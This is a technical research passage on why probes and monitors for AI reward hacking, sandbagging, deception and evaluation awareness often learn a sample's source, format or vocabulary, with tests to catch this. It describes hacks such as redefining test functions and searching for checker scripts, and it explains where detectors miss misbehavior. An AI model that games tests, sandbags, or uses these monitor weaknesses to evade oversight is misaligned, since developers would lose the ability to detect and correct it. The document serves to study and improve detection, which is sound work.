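When the model sees the prompt, the likelihood gap alone is nearly enough to identify the source. Without the prompt, perplexity is no better than guessing for the Llama models and tends to predict the wrong source for Ministral, but the activations still separate the summaries by source almost perfectly. So activations contain information about the source beyond likelihood, and matching samples on likelihood would not remove all the information about the source.

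The comparison is easy because BBC editors have a house style and the other summaries came from a machine. Ardoin and colleagues also ran a test closer to a developer's situation, in which two copies of the same model wrote the texts, each with a different random vector added to its activations. A small neural network could then tell the two copies' texts apart using the activations of an unmodified model. Its F1 score (an equal weighting of precision and recall) was at least 0.99 for the 8B models and about 0.85 for the 1B model. The researchers added this difference deliberately, as a kind of watermark, but a developer who steers the model toward misbehavior to get bad samples would also be adding one.

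The best evidence that activations encode surprise comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026). They sorted Llama-3.1-70B's activations by how improbable the model had found the latest token, then averaged them within each bin. The averages formed an ordered curve. Pushing activations toward the high-surprise end made the model less certain about its next token, so this information affects the model's predictions. Text with more surprising tokens should therefore have a different average activation, whatever its topic.

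In the same experiments, five chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters each processed answers to 20 questions, some their own and some from the other four. Every model's next-token predictions were more certain when it processed its own answers. This effect was absent in a model without chat training and nearly zero in models of about 2 billion parameters, so it may be weak in the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models used in the reward hacking experiments. The classifiers of Ardoin and colleagues did well at that size, presumably because a classifier can use style whether or not the effect is present.

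In a further control, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the model and the chat format fixed but replaced the model's side of some conversations with text from a small Qwen model. Surprise and uncertainty still formed curves in the activations, but the curves for the model's own text and the replacement text lay in nearly perpendicular directions. This is a large interaction in the mixing formula. If behavior is encoded in a similarly source-dependent way, a direction fitted on another model's text could fail on the trained model's own. Nobody has shown this for behavior, and because the replacement text came from a much smaller model, it probably differed in quality and style as well as authorship.

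Models can also judge authorship explicitly, though not very well. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) computed the mean difference between the model's activations on its own texts and on human ones. Adding this direction at the right layers made the model say it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model say it had written none. Without this intervention, the model judged about 52% to 66% of individual texts correctly, depending on the dataset. Its ability to tell its own writing from that of other chat models mostly disappeared when all texts were cut to the same length. *Know Thyself?* (2025), which tested ten models on one another's writing, also found them poor at recognizing their own.

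More capable models are somewhat better at recognizing text they didn't write, but partly for superficial reasons. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of inserted passages that contradicted its usual preferences, and never flagged its own. The main cue was a mismatch in style. In another test, the model cited hidden formatting tags that the evaluation software had left in some messages. Some models were also more likely to claim successful coding attempts as their own than failed ones. If their activations follow the same pattern as their answers, a direction for authorship could overlap with one for doing the task properly, even in data from a single source.

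### Why a probe uses source when behavior would be enough

A trained probe often uses source even when behavior alone separates the classes, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They considered probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest sample. If a second feature also separates the labels among the samples nearest the boundary, the probe gives it some weight because that widens the margin. This happens even when the intended feature classifies every sample correctly and is encoded in separate coordinates.

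An invented example shows the effect:

| Sample | Behavior feature | Source feature |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle hack, injected | 1 | 3 |
| Blatant hack, model's own | 4 | −3 |
| Ordinary clean solution, model's own | −1 | −3 |
| Exemplary clean solution, injected | −4 | 3 |

The sign of the behavior feature always gives the right label, with a margin of 1. But the probe learns the direction (1, 0.5) because its margin of 2.24 is the widest possible. If the model then writes a subtle hack of its own, with features (1, −3), the probe gives it a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and labels it clean.

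Both classes here have the same mix of sources, so a difference of means would give (5, 0) and ignore source. The probe still uses source, because source predicts the label among the hard cases. Equal source counts therefore protect a probe less than they protect a difference of means.

The theorem covers max-margin training, while most developers use logistic regression. On data that a linear boundary can separate, logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution if it is trained long enough without regularization. A few dozen examples in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always separable. Regularization and early stopping change the solution, but there is no particular reason to expect them to make the detector track behavior rather than source.

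Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) may have seen this effect in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam from 1 to 10 real spam emails and had GPT-4o mini write more. Doubling the number of examples with generated emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance fell, and they suggest that the probes had begun to fit the style of the generated text. The mixing formula would predict this, since most of the spam and none of the legitimate mail was now generated. But some of the generated emails were near-copies of one another, which alone could have hurt the probes.

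The theorem also implies that fitting a second probe for source and projecting its direction out of the activations is an unreliable fix. The source probe will often give some weight to behavior, so the projection removes part of the signal the detector needs. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage grew with the correlation between source and behavior. At the extreme, where every bad sample is off-policy and every good one is on-policy, the two probes have identical training labels and are the same probe, so projecting out the source direction also removes the behavior direction.

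### When source and label coincide

At that extreme, no method of analysis can help. If b and s are equal for every sample, the additive model becomes

h = μ + b·(β + σ) + noise

and only the sum β + σ affects the data. In the toy example the sum is (1, 5). It could consist of β = (1, 0) and σ = (0, 5), as before. It could also be all behavior or all source, and each version would generate datasets with exactly the same probabilities. An AUROC, a cross-validation score or a significance test is a calculation on the dataset, so its results have the same distribution in all three cases. More samples of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the sum.

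The three cases differ greatly once the detector is applied to the model's own rollouts. Its AUROC there is 0.56 in the original case, but would be above 0.999 if the shift were all behavior and 0.5 if it were all source.

An assumption from outside the data, or samples of a missing kind, can separate the effect of the behavior from the effect of the source. Of the missing kinds, bad on-policy samples are more useful, since comparing them with good on-policy ones gives β directly. Good off-policy samples give σ, and subtracting it leaves β + γ if there is an interaction. This sum is the effect of the behavior in the other source's text.

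If a few samples break the pattern, the two shifts can be separated in principle, but the estimate is very noisy. Suppose half the samples are bad, half are off-policy, and source matches the label in 95% of cases. A regression on both properties then estimates the behavior shift with about five times the variance it would have if source and label were unrelated. At 99%, the factor is about 25. Only ten samples in a dataset of 1,000 would then break the pattern, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on them.

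## How labels become tied to source, prompt and wording

Published datasets often reach or approach this extreme because the usual ways of getting bad samples leave traces that the good samples lack. Most studies that look for such traces concern lying, harmful requests or models that notice they are being tested. Few concern reward hacking, but a developer who needs reward hacks quickly would collect them in the same ways.

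Some of these traces are legitimate evidence. In the LeetCode example, the definition of `run_tests()` is part of the hack, because without it the answer is just a wrong solution. A detector can rely on that definition, though the detector will miss other kinds of hacks. A comment such as "skip the real tests" is good evidence too, but the same code without the comment would still be a hack, so a detector that relies on comments fails once the model stops writing them. The teacher's variable names correlate with hacking only because one model wrote all the hacks. A cue isn't part of the behavior if the sample's label would still be correct after removing only that cue.

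### A different model or dataset for each label

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Their detector is a probe on text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the finished text, so it has no access to the tested model's activations. In an evaluation that mixed answers from different models, it caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% interval 82% to 94%). When the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model, it caught 2% (0% to 8%). Flagging one answer in twenty at random would catch 5%.

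The best evidence for what went wrong is a control without any deception, in which probes of the same kind also separated one model's honest answers from another's very accurately, so they must have learned which model wrote the text. Switching to activations would probably not help, since Ardoin and colleagues found that activations identify a text's source almost perfectly.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a weaker but trusted model rates how suspicious each answer looks. The ratings mostly depended on whether the answer was right, with wrong answers rated more suspicious (a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion). Wrong answers are only partly a sign of sandbagging, because an honest model also gives them when it doesn't know the answer. A method that instead checks a model's consistency across contexts caught 67% of the sandbagging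 with 5% false alarms, so sandbagging can be detected to some extent without relying on the author's identity.

Taking each label from a different dataset creates the same confound. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). They labeled each problem by the benchmark it came from. A linear probe on the activations at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the benchmark necessarily also reached 100%, because the two sets of labels were identical.

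The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted its predictions. The probe's accuracy on the remainder was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format accounts for the entire separation.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because benchmark and label coincide, so subtracting the average effect of the benchmark also subtracts that of the reasoning type. The probe would have dropped to chance even if the model represented the type of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal. They suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and length, but leave this for future work. Option count can't fully explain the probe's original accuracy, since the probe was still nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with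 four options each.

They also offer evidence that doesn't depend on the regression. When they compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types, it was closest to the description of the intended type in 42.5% of cases, which they consider only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance. With about 750 answers, though, that is roughly five standard errors above chance. In another test, pushing the activations from one type toward another had no clear advantage over pushing them in random directions, but it used at most 15 problems. The study therefore shows that the original claim, that such a probe detects types of reasoning, had no support, but not that format explains everything the probe found.

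### Format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real user requests. Researchers usually look for it with probes trained on benchmark questions and user prompts. The two sets also differ in layout, since many benchmark questions are multiple choice and few user prompts are.

To separate the two, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added the missing combinations. A language model rewrote user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as benchmark questions. For test material with a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning dataset. The probes used Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token. The table shows the share of each group that they classified as evaluation:

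| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions (test) | MuTual opening lines (test) | ShareGPT prompts (real use) | ShareGPT prompts in benchmark format (real use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ShareGPT prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe followed the layout almost perfectly. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups. Formality can't explain it either, because rewriting the user prompts in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites initially contained a filled-in answer, which hid part of the probe's dependence on layout. Until Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewrites as evaluation.

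*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second probe as recovering "a genuine context signal", but the design can't establish this, because every real-use prompt still comes from ShareGPT, in original or rewritten form, and none of the test prompts do. In the mixing formula, the layout imbalance is much smaller than before, but the source imbalance is still 1.

Two results suggest that the second probe learned the source. It classified every MuTual line as evaluation, although the opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test without its question. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as real use. A probe that recognized tests in general should have classified at least some of them as evaluation.

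Layout is incidental if the detector is meant to detect that somebody is testing the model, because a test can have any layout. But if it is meant to detect that the model thinks it is being tested, and the model bases this belief on layout, the detector should respond to layout.

Small models seem to rely on formatting and artificial-looking details to tell tests from real use. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as one or the other and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, these features made up over 90% of the stated reasons. Near 12 billion parameters, their share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons were inferences about the prompt's purpose or memories of specific benchmarks. A model's stated reasons may not match what it computes. But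 test-like features do affect the models' answers, because editing the prompts to remove them changed the answer from test to real use in 48% of cases on average.

### Instructions and reasoning text

The easiest way to get examples of bad behavior is to instruct a model to produce them. A developer can give the same model one system prompt that calls for honesty and another that calls for deception, then label the answers by prompt. All the answers come from one model, but the instruction differs with the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the choice of instructions for creating the training data explains 70% of a deception probe's performance, far more than any other factor it examined.

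*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much worse probes detect sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias without such cues. When the researchers filtered out the tokens that gave the behavior away, such as system prompts and revealing passages in the model's reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behavior without putting it into words. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

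The sandbagging probe scores 0.51, which is no better than guessing. However, models trained to misbehave also differ from the originals in other ways, so distribution shift may account for some of the drop. Other researchers found a similar drop when they trained 13 models to lie. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on lies produced by prompting.

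Probes can work without these cues in some larger models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) first asked models multiple-choice questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to change their answers. The probes had to tell whether the answer given under pressure matched the earlier belief, without seeing the model's reasoning. Since the models gave both the honest and the deceptive answers under pressure, the pressure alone couldn't reveal the label. One probe scored close to the maximum on Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, but on the study's main dataset, every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. The reward hacking experiments described earlier used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, in which a probe may have little to use apart from the text.

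The same difficulty arises with reward hacks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trained a small encoder on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of transcripts of AI agents doing command-line tasks. The encoder reads the transcripts, not the agents' activations, so its results show how much can be inferred from the text alone.

The agents in this dataset hacked because an added instruction told them to. The instruction is visible in the original transcripts, where a classifier that only counts words in the first two actions reaches an AUROC of about 0.97. Belenky and colleagues excluded these transcripts but kept another version of the same runs. In that version, the dataset's creators had removed the instruction, and a language model had reworded the agent's messages to remove explicit references to hacking. The agents were therefore still told to carry out every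 hack in the data that Belenky and colleagues used.

Belenky and colleagues found that in 34% of the reworded hacks, the agent still referred to its assignment in its messages, for example by calling itself a red-team agent. This happened in only 0.08% of the runs where the agent had the same instruction but no hack earned a reward. They dropped the affected hacks, which left 2,386 hacks, 2,376 runs with the instruction but no rewarded hack, and 2,352 ordinary successes without the instruction.

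The label is still linked to the way the data was collected in two ways. All the hacks follow the instruction, but only half of the other runs do, which is an imbalance of about 0.5 in the mixing formula. Also, the dataset's description mentions rewording only for the hacks, so the encoder could have learned to recognize the rewording model's style.

The researchers then tested how much the encoder depended on the agent's messages:

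| Input | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.947 | 83% |
| Messages removed for the test only | 0.621 | 9% |
| Messages removed for both training and the test | 0.763 | 23% |

Most of the detector's performance comes from the messages. Belenky and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning in them, but removing the messages also removes any trace of the rewording. When another model paraphrased 30 hacks that the encoder had caught, using neutral technical language, the encoder still caught 23. This doesn't show whether the encoder detects the reasoning or the rewording, because a language model had reworded both versions of the texts. A better test would be to reword the ordinary successes in the same way and see whether the encoder starts to flag them.

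Scores from judges that read the transcript can also depend on the instruction. GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.05 to ordinary successes and 0.94 to runs that had the instruction but no rewarded hack. Some of these runs may have been failed hacks, so some of the suspicion may have been justified.

When the encoder trained without messages caught a hack, it relied on better cues, such as commands that search for the checking script or look for secrets in its files. Inspecting the checker is often a step toward a hack, though it isn't one in itself. The encoder missed hacks made up of ordinary commands like `ls` and `cat`. Its AUROC of 0.763 is lower than 0.947, but more of it probably comes from what the agent did.

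### Vocabulary

Bad samples often share words that good samples rarely contain. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent that had near-perfect scores even across datasets. Removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

A probe with no signal scores 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means the activations still differ between the two groups along the probe's direction. At 0.10, the probe ranks the harmless prompt above the malicious one 90% of the time, and reversing its sign would give a score of 0.90. The ranking may have reversed because deleting telltale words damages malicious prompts more than harmless ones. This would create a new difference between the groups, perhaps in length or fluency, and the probe might respond to it with the wrong sign. A developer would need labeled examples to detect the reversal and make use of it.

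The experiment shows that these probes depended heavily on particular words, but the models may still represent intent. Testing whether they do would require fitting new probes on malicious and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary. In a small pilot study, this kind of training made the probes more robust.

In everyday use, detectors that depend on vocabulary raise false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for harmful intent often flag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. Such terms appear in harmful examples partly because of how the data was collected, but also because a request for help with a dangerous pathogen has to mention biology. A microbiologist's question has to mention it too, so the terms are evidence about the topic but only weak evidence about intent.

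The same researchers found that probes trained on a base model still reached an AUROC of up to 0.989 after the model was fine-tuned to use a cipher that replaces individual characters. The probes therefore can't depend on the literal spelling of the words, but they could still depend on vocabulary, because a model that has learned the cipher may represent the decoded words much as it does ordinary ones.

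### Likelihood

A detector could also depend on how the model's predictions behave, regardless of the text's subject. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined whether deception probes in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters merely measure entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token.

The results contradicted the hypothesis that the probes measured only entropy. If they had, regressing entropy out should have lowered AUROC to about 0.5, but it changed AUROC by no more than 0.004. The strongest correlation with entropy was 0.454, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation. Entropy may still contribute, since a probe with a nearly perfect score can lose one of several redundant cues without doing noticeably worse.

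Entropy, though, depends only on the model's predictions, while likelihood also depends on which token the text contains. Suppose a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Its entropy is only 0.06 nats, but if the text contains the second token, the surprise (negative log-likelihood) is 4.6 nats. When a model samples its own text, average surprise equals average entropy, so a test of entropy is also informative about likelihood. In text from another source, such as injected samples, the two can differ a lot. The negative result for entropy is therefore not evidence that a detector fitted on injected samples does not use the likelihood gap.

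These deception probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the researchers varied the writing style in eight ways. Adding some of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC to about 0.98 on styles the probes hadn't seen. The original data's uniform style came from how the data happened to be collected, and in this case more varied data largely fixed the problem.

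### Scores on another dataset

A detector that has learned the incidental features of one dataset should do poorly on another dataset with different ones. An independent researcher tested this with three datasets of honest and deceptive answers that the AI safety organization Apollo Research had collected from Llama-3.3-70B. The datasets cover role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. The researcher ran these answers through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and fitted a separate probe for each model and dataset.

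The probes had mean AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out answers from the dataset they were fitted on, but the mean was 0.468 across the 30 combinations that used a different dataset. In all five models, probes fitted on role-playing tended to reverse the ranking, placing honest answers above sandbagging ones, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 combinations averaged about 0.52, close to chance.

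In the sandbagging data, a question's topic also predicts its label. Nearly all the sandbagging was on questions about hazardous knowledge, and nearly all the honest answers were on general knowledge, so a rule that used only the question's original dataset scored 0.946. Probes fitted on this data scored 0.99 or higher even in the smallest model. A probe could score almost as high by recognizing the topic alone, but nobody has checked whether the probes do this.

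In a follow-up, the researcher looked at how the result depends on which tokens the probe averages. The role-playing answers are free dialogue, while the sandbagging answers contain reasoning and then a multiple-choice answer in a fixed structure. The researcher replaced each sandbagging answer with a single sentence that stated only the chosen option, then scored both versions with probes fitted on role-playing. In Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROCs were:

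| Tokens averaged | Original answer | One-sentence template |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same edit raised the score under one averaging rule and lowered it under the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.40 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.45). A seemingly minor choice in how the detector reads a sample can therefore decide which accidental differences affect its score. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the template also deletes the reasoning, and it doesn't show that four tokens is the right number.

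*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers an explanation for such failures. The directions that a probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training data, while other directions encode the intended contrast more abstractly and generalize better to other data. When a language model selected directions by looking at the examples that scored highest and lowest on each, probes built from its selections closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable selection on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

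Some probes do transfer to new prompt formats. *Rift* (2026) tested deception probes across formats and found a mean AUROC of 0.873 for models in the same family. Transfer between families was more fragile once text lengths were matched, and *Rift* describes transfer across formats and families as "partly entangled with prompt structure". Such probes probably detect both something shared between kinds of deception and something specific to the prompts.

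### Harmful requests and harmful answers

A label can also depend on the prompt even when the prompt doesn't tell the model to misbehave. Unsafe answers usually follow harmful requests, so a detector can predict them fairly well by recognizing the request. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests and for unsafe answers in four model families. The probes had an AUROC of 0.98 for the requests and 0.83 for the answers.

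A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.83 even if it detects only whether the request is harmful and nothing about the answer. Suppose half of the requests are harmful, the model complies with half of those, and all its other answers are safe. A probe that detects harmful requests perfectly gives every unsafe answer a high score. It gives the same high score to refusals of harmful requests, which are one third of the safe answers, and a low score to the other two thirds, which follow harmless requests. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

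In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained to detect harmful requests scored the case 0.998, and a probe trained to predict unsafe answers scored it 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful but the model's answer was safe.

The second of these probes comes from a later experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained new probes directly on whether the answer was unsafe, as judged by other models. The probes used only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On Llama, they reached an AUROC of 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone. Recognizing that a request is harmful can't help with the second score, so the probe must have picked up something else about the prompt or the model's reaction to it that predicts whether the model will comply.

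Li and colleagues also had to repair their data for these new probes. In the earlier version, the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the label, and the same requests appeared in both the training and test sets. In another scenario, which varied the persona in the conversation, response length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama. The item numbers are clearly an accident of how the data was collected. Response length is more debatable, since refusals do tend to be short, though they can also be long.

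Even a prompt-only probe that predicts compliance this well would be of little use for sorting rollouts during reinforcement learning, because it gives every rollout for a prompt the same score. Subtracting that score from each reward leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged, so the penalty has no effect. Dropping or routing the flagged rollouts would affect the whole group, including honest solutions.

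## Testing whether a detector reads behavior or source

A developer can catch most of these failures before using a detector. The easiest tests need only labels and scores, so it makes sense to run them first. Later tests need new data, new training runs or changes to the model's activations.

### Count the samples by source and label

The first test is to count the samples by source and label, which doesn't require the detector. For the early steps of the run with injected hacks, two of the four cells in that table would have been empty or nearly empty, because the teacher wrote no clean solutions and the model wrote hardly any hacks. A developer who finds such gaps should collect the missing samples before going on.

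The count should cover the prompt, the dataset, any rewording and the labeling method as well as the model that wrote the text, because all of these can differ between good and bad samples. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined examples of reward hacking from eleven public datasets and kept this kind of information, including which model wrote each response and whether someone had deliberately elicited the hack. From one dataset of AI agent runs, they took 286 hacking runs and 286 normal ones. For each hacking run, they looked first for a normal run with the same task and model, then for one with a similar task, and otherwise accepted any normal run. Counting the runs by model and label would show how often these fallbacks left the two groups with different models.

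A balanced table rules out only the sources that the developer recorded. An unbalanced table shows that the detector could use source, but not whether it does.

### Fill in a two-by-two table of scores

Suppose the developer now has some samples of each kind and averages the detector's scores in each cell. In an invented example, the averages are:

| Source | Hack | Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 0.90 | 0.80 |
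| The model's own | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A developer who had scores only for injected hacks and the model's own solves would see 0.90 and 0.20, a gap of 0.70. Injected solves differ from the model's own solves only in source, yet they score 0.60 higher. Changing the behavior from injected solves to injected hacks adds only the remaining 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 would flag a typical injected solve and miss a typical hack by the model itself.

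In this example, hacking raises the average score by 0.10 in both rows. If the model's own hacks scored 0.20 instead of 0.30, the detector would, on average, score them no higher than the model's non-hacks, even though the injected samples would still show a gap of 0.10. The bottom row matters most for a detector that will score on-policy rollouts.

Averages leave out the spread of the scores. If scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.02, a gap of 0.10 gives an AUROC above 0.999 within that source. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the AUROC is only 0.64. The developer should therefore also calculate a separate AUROC for each source. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly calculates the AUROC among attempts at the same programming problem and averages over 239 problems, so a detector can't raise its AUROC by recognizing which problems tend to lead to cheating.

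The model's own hacks are usually the hardest samples to get. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and only ten hacks, the 95% interval for the gap in the bottom row would run from about −0.02 to 0.22, even with many solves. With forty hacks, it would run from about 0.04 to 0.16.

### Run the finished detector on good samples from two sources

If the model rarely hacks, the two cells with good samples are much easier to fill, and they can be used for a separate test. The developer runs the finished detector on good samples from both sources and measures how well its score separates the two sources. Neither group contains the behavior, so a detector that responds only to behavior should have an AUROC of about 0.5.

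It may seem just as good to train a new probe to predict source from the same activations. But that shows only whether the activations contain the source, and judging by Ardoin and colleagues' results they nearly always will. The detector may still ignore it. In the earlier toy example, behavior shifts the first coordinate by 1 and source shifts the second by 5, which gives these AUROCs:

| Detector's direction | Hacks against solves, model's own rollouts | Source, finished detector on good samples | Source, newly trained probe |
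|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 0.56 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| (1, 1) | 0.69 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.94 | above 0.999 |
| (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.50 | above 0.999 |

The new probe gives the same result for all four detectors, including the one that ignores source completely.

A detector can score high on this test and still be useful. The direction (1, 0.5) separates the sources with an AUROC of 0.94 but loses only 0.02 on the model's own rollouts, where source doesn't vary. In a batch that mixes sources, though, it would rank a good injected solution above one of the model's own hacks 83% of the time.

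The good samples from each source have to be equally good. If the teacher's solutions sometimes hard-code an answer, the detector may be right to give them higher scores. A detector can pass this test and still respond to source in bad samples, so it is worth filling in the full table if possible.

### Control tasks, placebos and random directions

Another way to judge a detector is to compare it with versions that can't have learned the behavior. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used an early control of this kind in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Such a probe might have found grammar in the activations or memorized which tag goes with each word. To find out which, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probes on these tags, which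 a probe can learn only by memorizing words.

A linear probe got 97.2% right on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. Although the network did slightly better on the real task, its high control score makes its result much weaker evidence about what the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang also note that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. This is another reason not to conclude much from a newly trained source probe.

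*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticizes this design. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the task may be fairly trivial and unlike language.

A more recent control is easier to adapt to test for source. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they had learned more than position.

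For a detector of misbehavior, the developer would shuffle the labels within each source and fit the detector again. The shuffled labels still correlate with source but no longer with behavior. Suppose 90% of the bad samples and 10% of the good ones are off-policy. A detector that learns only source would score 0.90 on the shuffled labels. If the detector fitted to the real labels scores 0.93 on them, source could account for most of its performance. If source and label coincide completely, shuffling changes nothing, so the two scores are equal.

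A placebo direction, like the one for vampires and werewolves, is built from an unrelated contrast and tested on the same labels. One placebo is a weak control, because a real direction that is no better than a placebo will still beat it half the time, but would beat all 19 of a set of placebos only one time in 20. The sign of a placebo direction is arbitrary, so a placebo AUROC of 0.1 is as worrying as one of 0.9.

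Random directions are easier to make, but they are usually a weaker baseline. Qwen3-4B's activations have 2,560 dimensions. If they had equal noise in every dimension, a typical random direction would separate two sources that are 5 standard deviations apart with an AUROC of about 0.53. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction built from text probably lies closer to the high-variance directions than a random one does.

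A detector can beat all of these and still depend on source, because a direction fitted on injected hacks and the model's own solves captures a difference in source that a placebo built from a single author's sentences lacks. A more demanding placebo would contrast injected solves with the model's own solves. These differ in source but involve no hacking, so on confounded data this placebo should do about as well as a detector that has learned only source.

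### Blind baselines in membership inference

A surface baseline is a classifier that uses features such as word counts, length and formatting, and has no access to what the model computed about behavior. Likelihood should be a separate baseline, with average log-probability per token as its only feature, because a classifier that uses only the text can miss a likelihood gap.

Membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data, shows what can happen without such baselines. For most large models, researchers have no random sample of texts that the developer held out from training, so they assemble groups of likely members and non-members afterward. The two groups have often come from different periods.

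Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight published evaluation datasets with "blind" classifiers, which never query the model. In one dataset, WikiMIA, the members (texts treated as training data) are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best published method identified 43.2% of the members. Checking only whether every date in the text was before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%. Blind classifiers beat the published methods on all eight datasets, although in one case the margin was only 2.7% to 2.5%.

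Matching the dates did not always help. For another dataset, researchers had taken only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the online library Project Gutenberg had added the members earlier than the non-members and had changed the format of its prefaces in between, for instance from links ending in ".htm" to links ending in ".html". With 1% false alarms, a blind classifier identified 55.1% of the members, while the best published method identified 18.8%. In a dataset of image captions, software had translated the non-members' captions into English, and some characters appeared almost only in the members' captions. A developer who has a language model reword only the bad samples could create the same kind of difference.

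When the blind score is better than a published method's, the dataset can't show whether that method detects membership at all. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models for which a random split of the data exists.

### Subtracting a baseline can mislead

When a blind classifier does well, one possible correction is to subtract its score from the detector's and treat the difference as real signal. Braun (2026) tried this in *Excess Separability* on benchmark contamination, where test questions have ended up in a model's training data. A probe has to separate suspect questions from reference questions the model should not have seen.

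The protocol starts with a requirement of exchangeability. If there is no contamination, someone who sees only the text of a question should do no better than chance at guessing which group it came from. The baseline classifier then gets four kinds of "nuisance" features, which can differ between the groups for reasons other than contamination:

- the average of the question's token embeddings, before the model has processed them
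- short strings of characters
- simple measures such as length and the share of digits
- likelihood statistics from another model that has not trained on the data

Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy. Braun tested this measure on simulated activations without any contamination, where a test at the 5% level should falsely report contamination 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was 3% with 96 control features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. Adding features made the classifier worse because it had to estimate more weights from the same number of samples. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which raised the excess separability.

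To avoid this, Braun compared the probe's accuracy across layers, with weights w that sum to zero:

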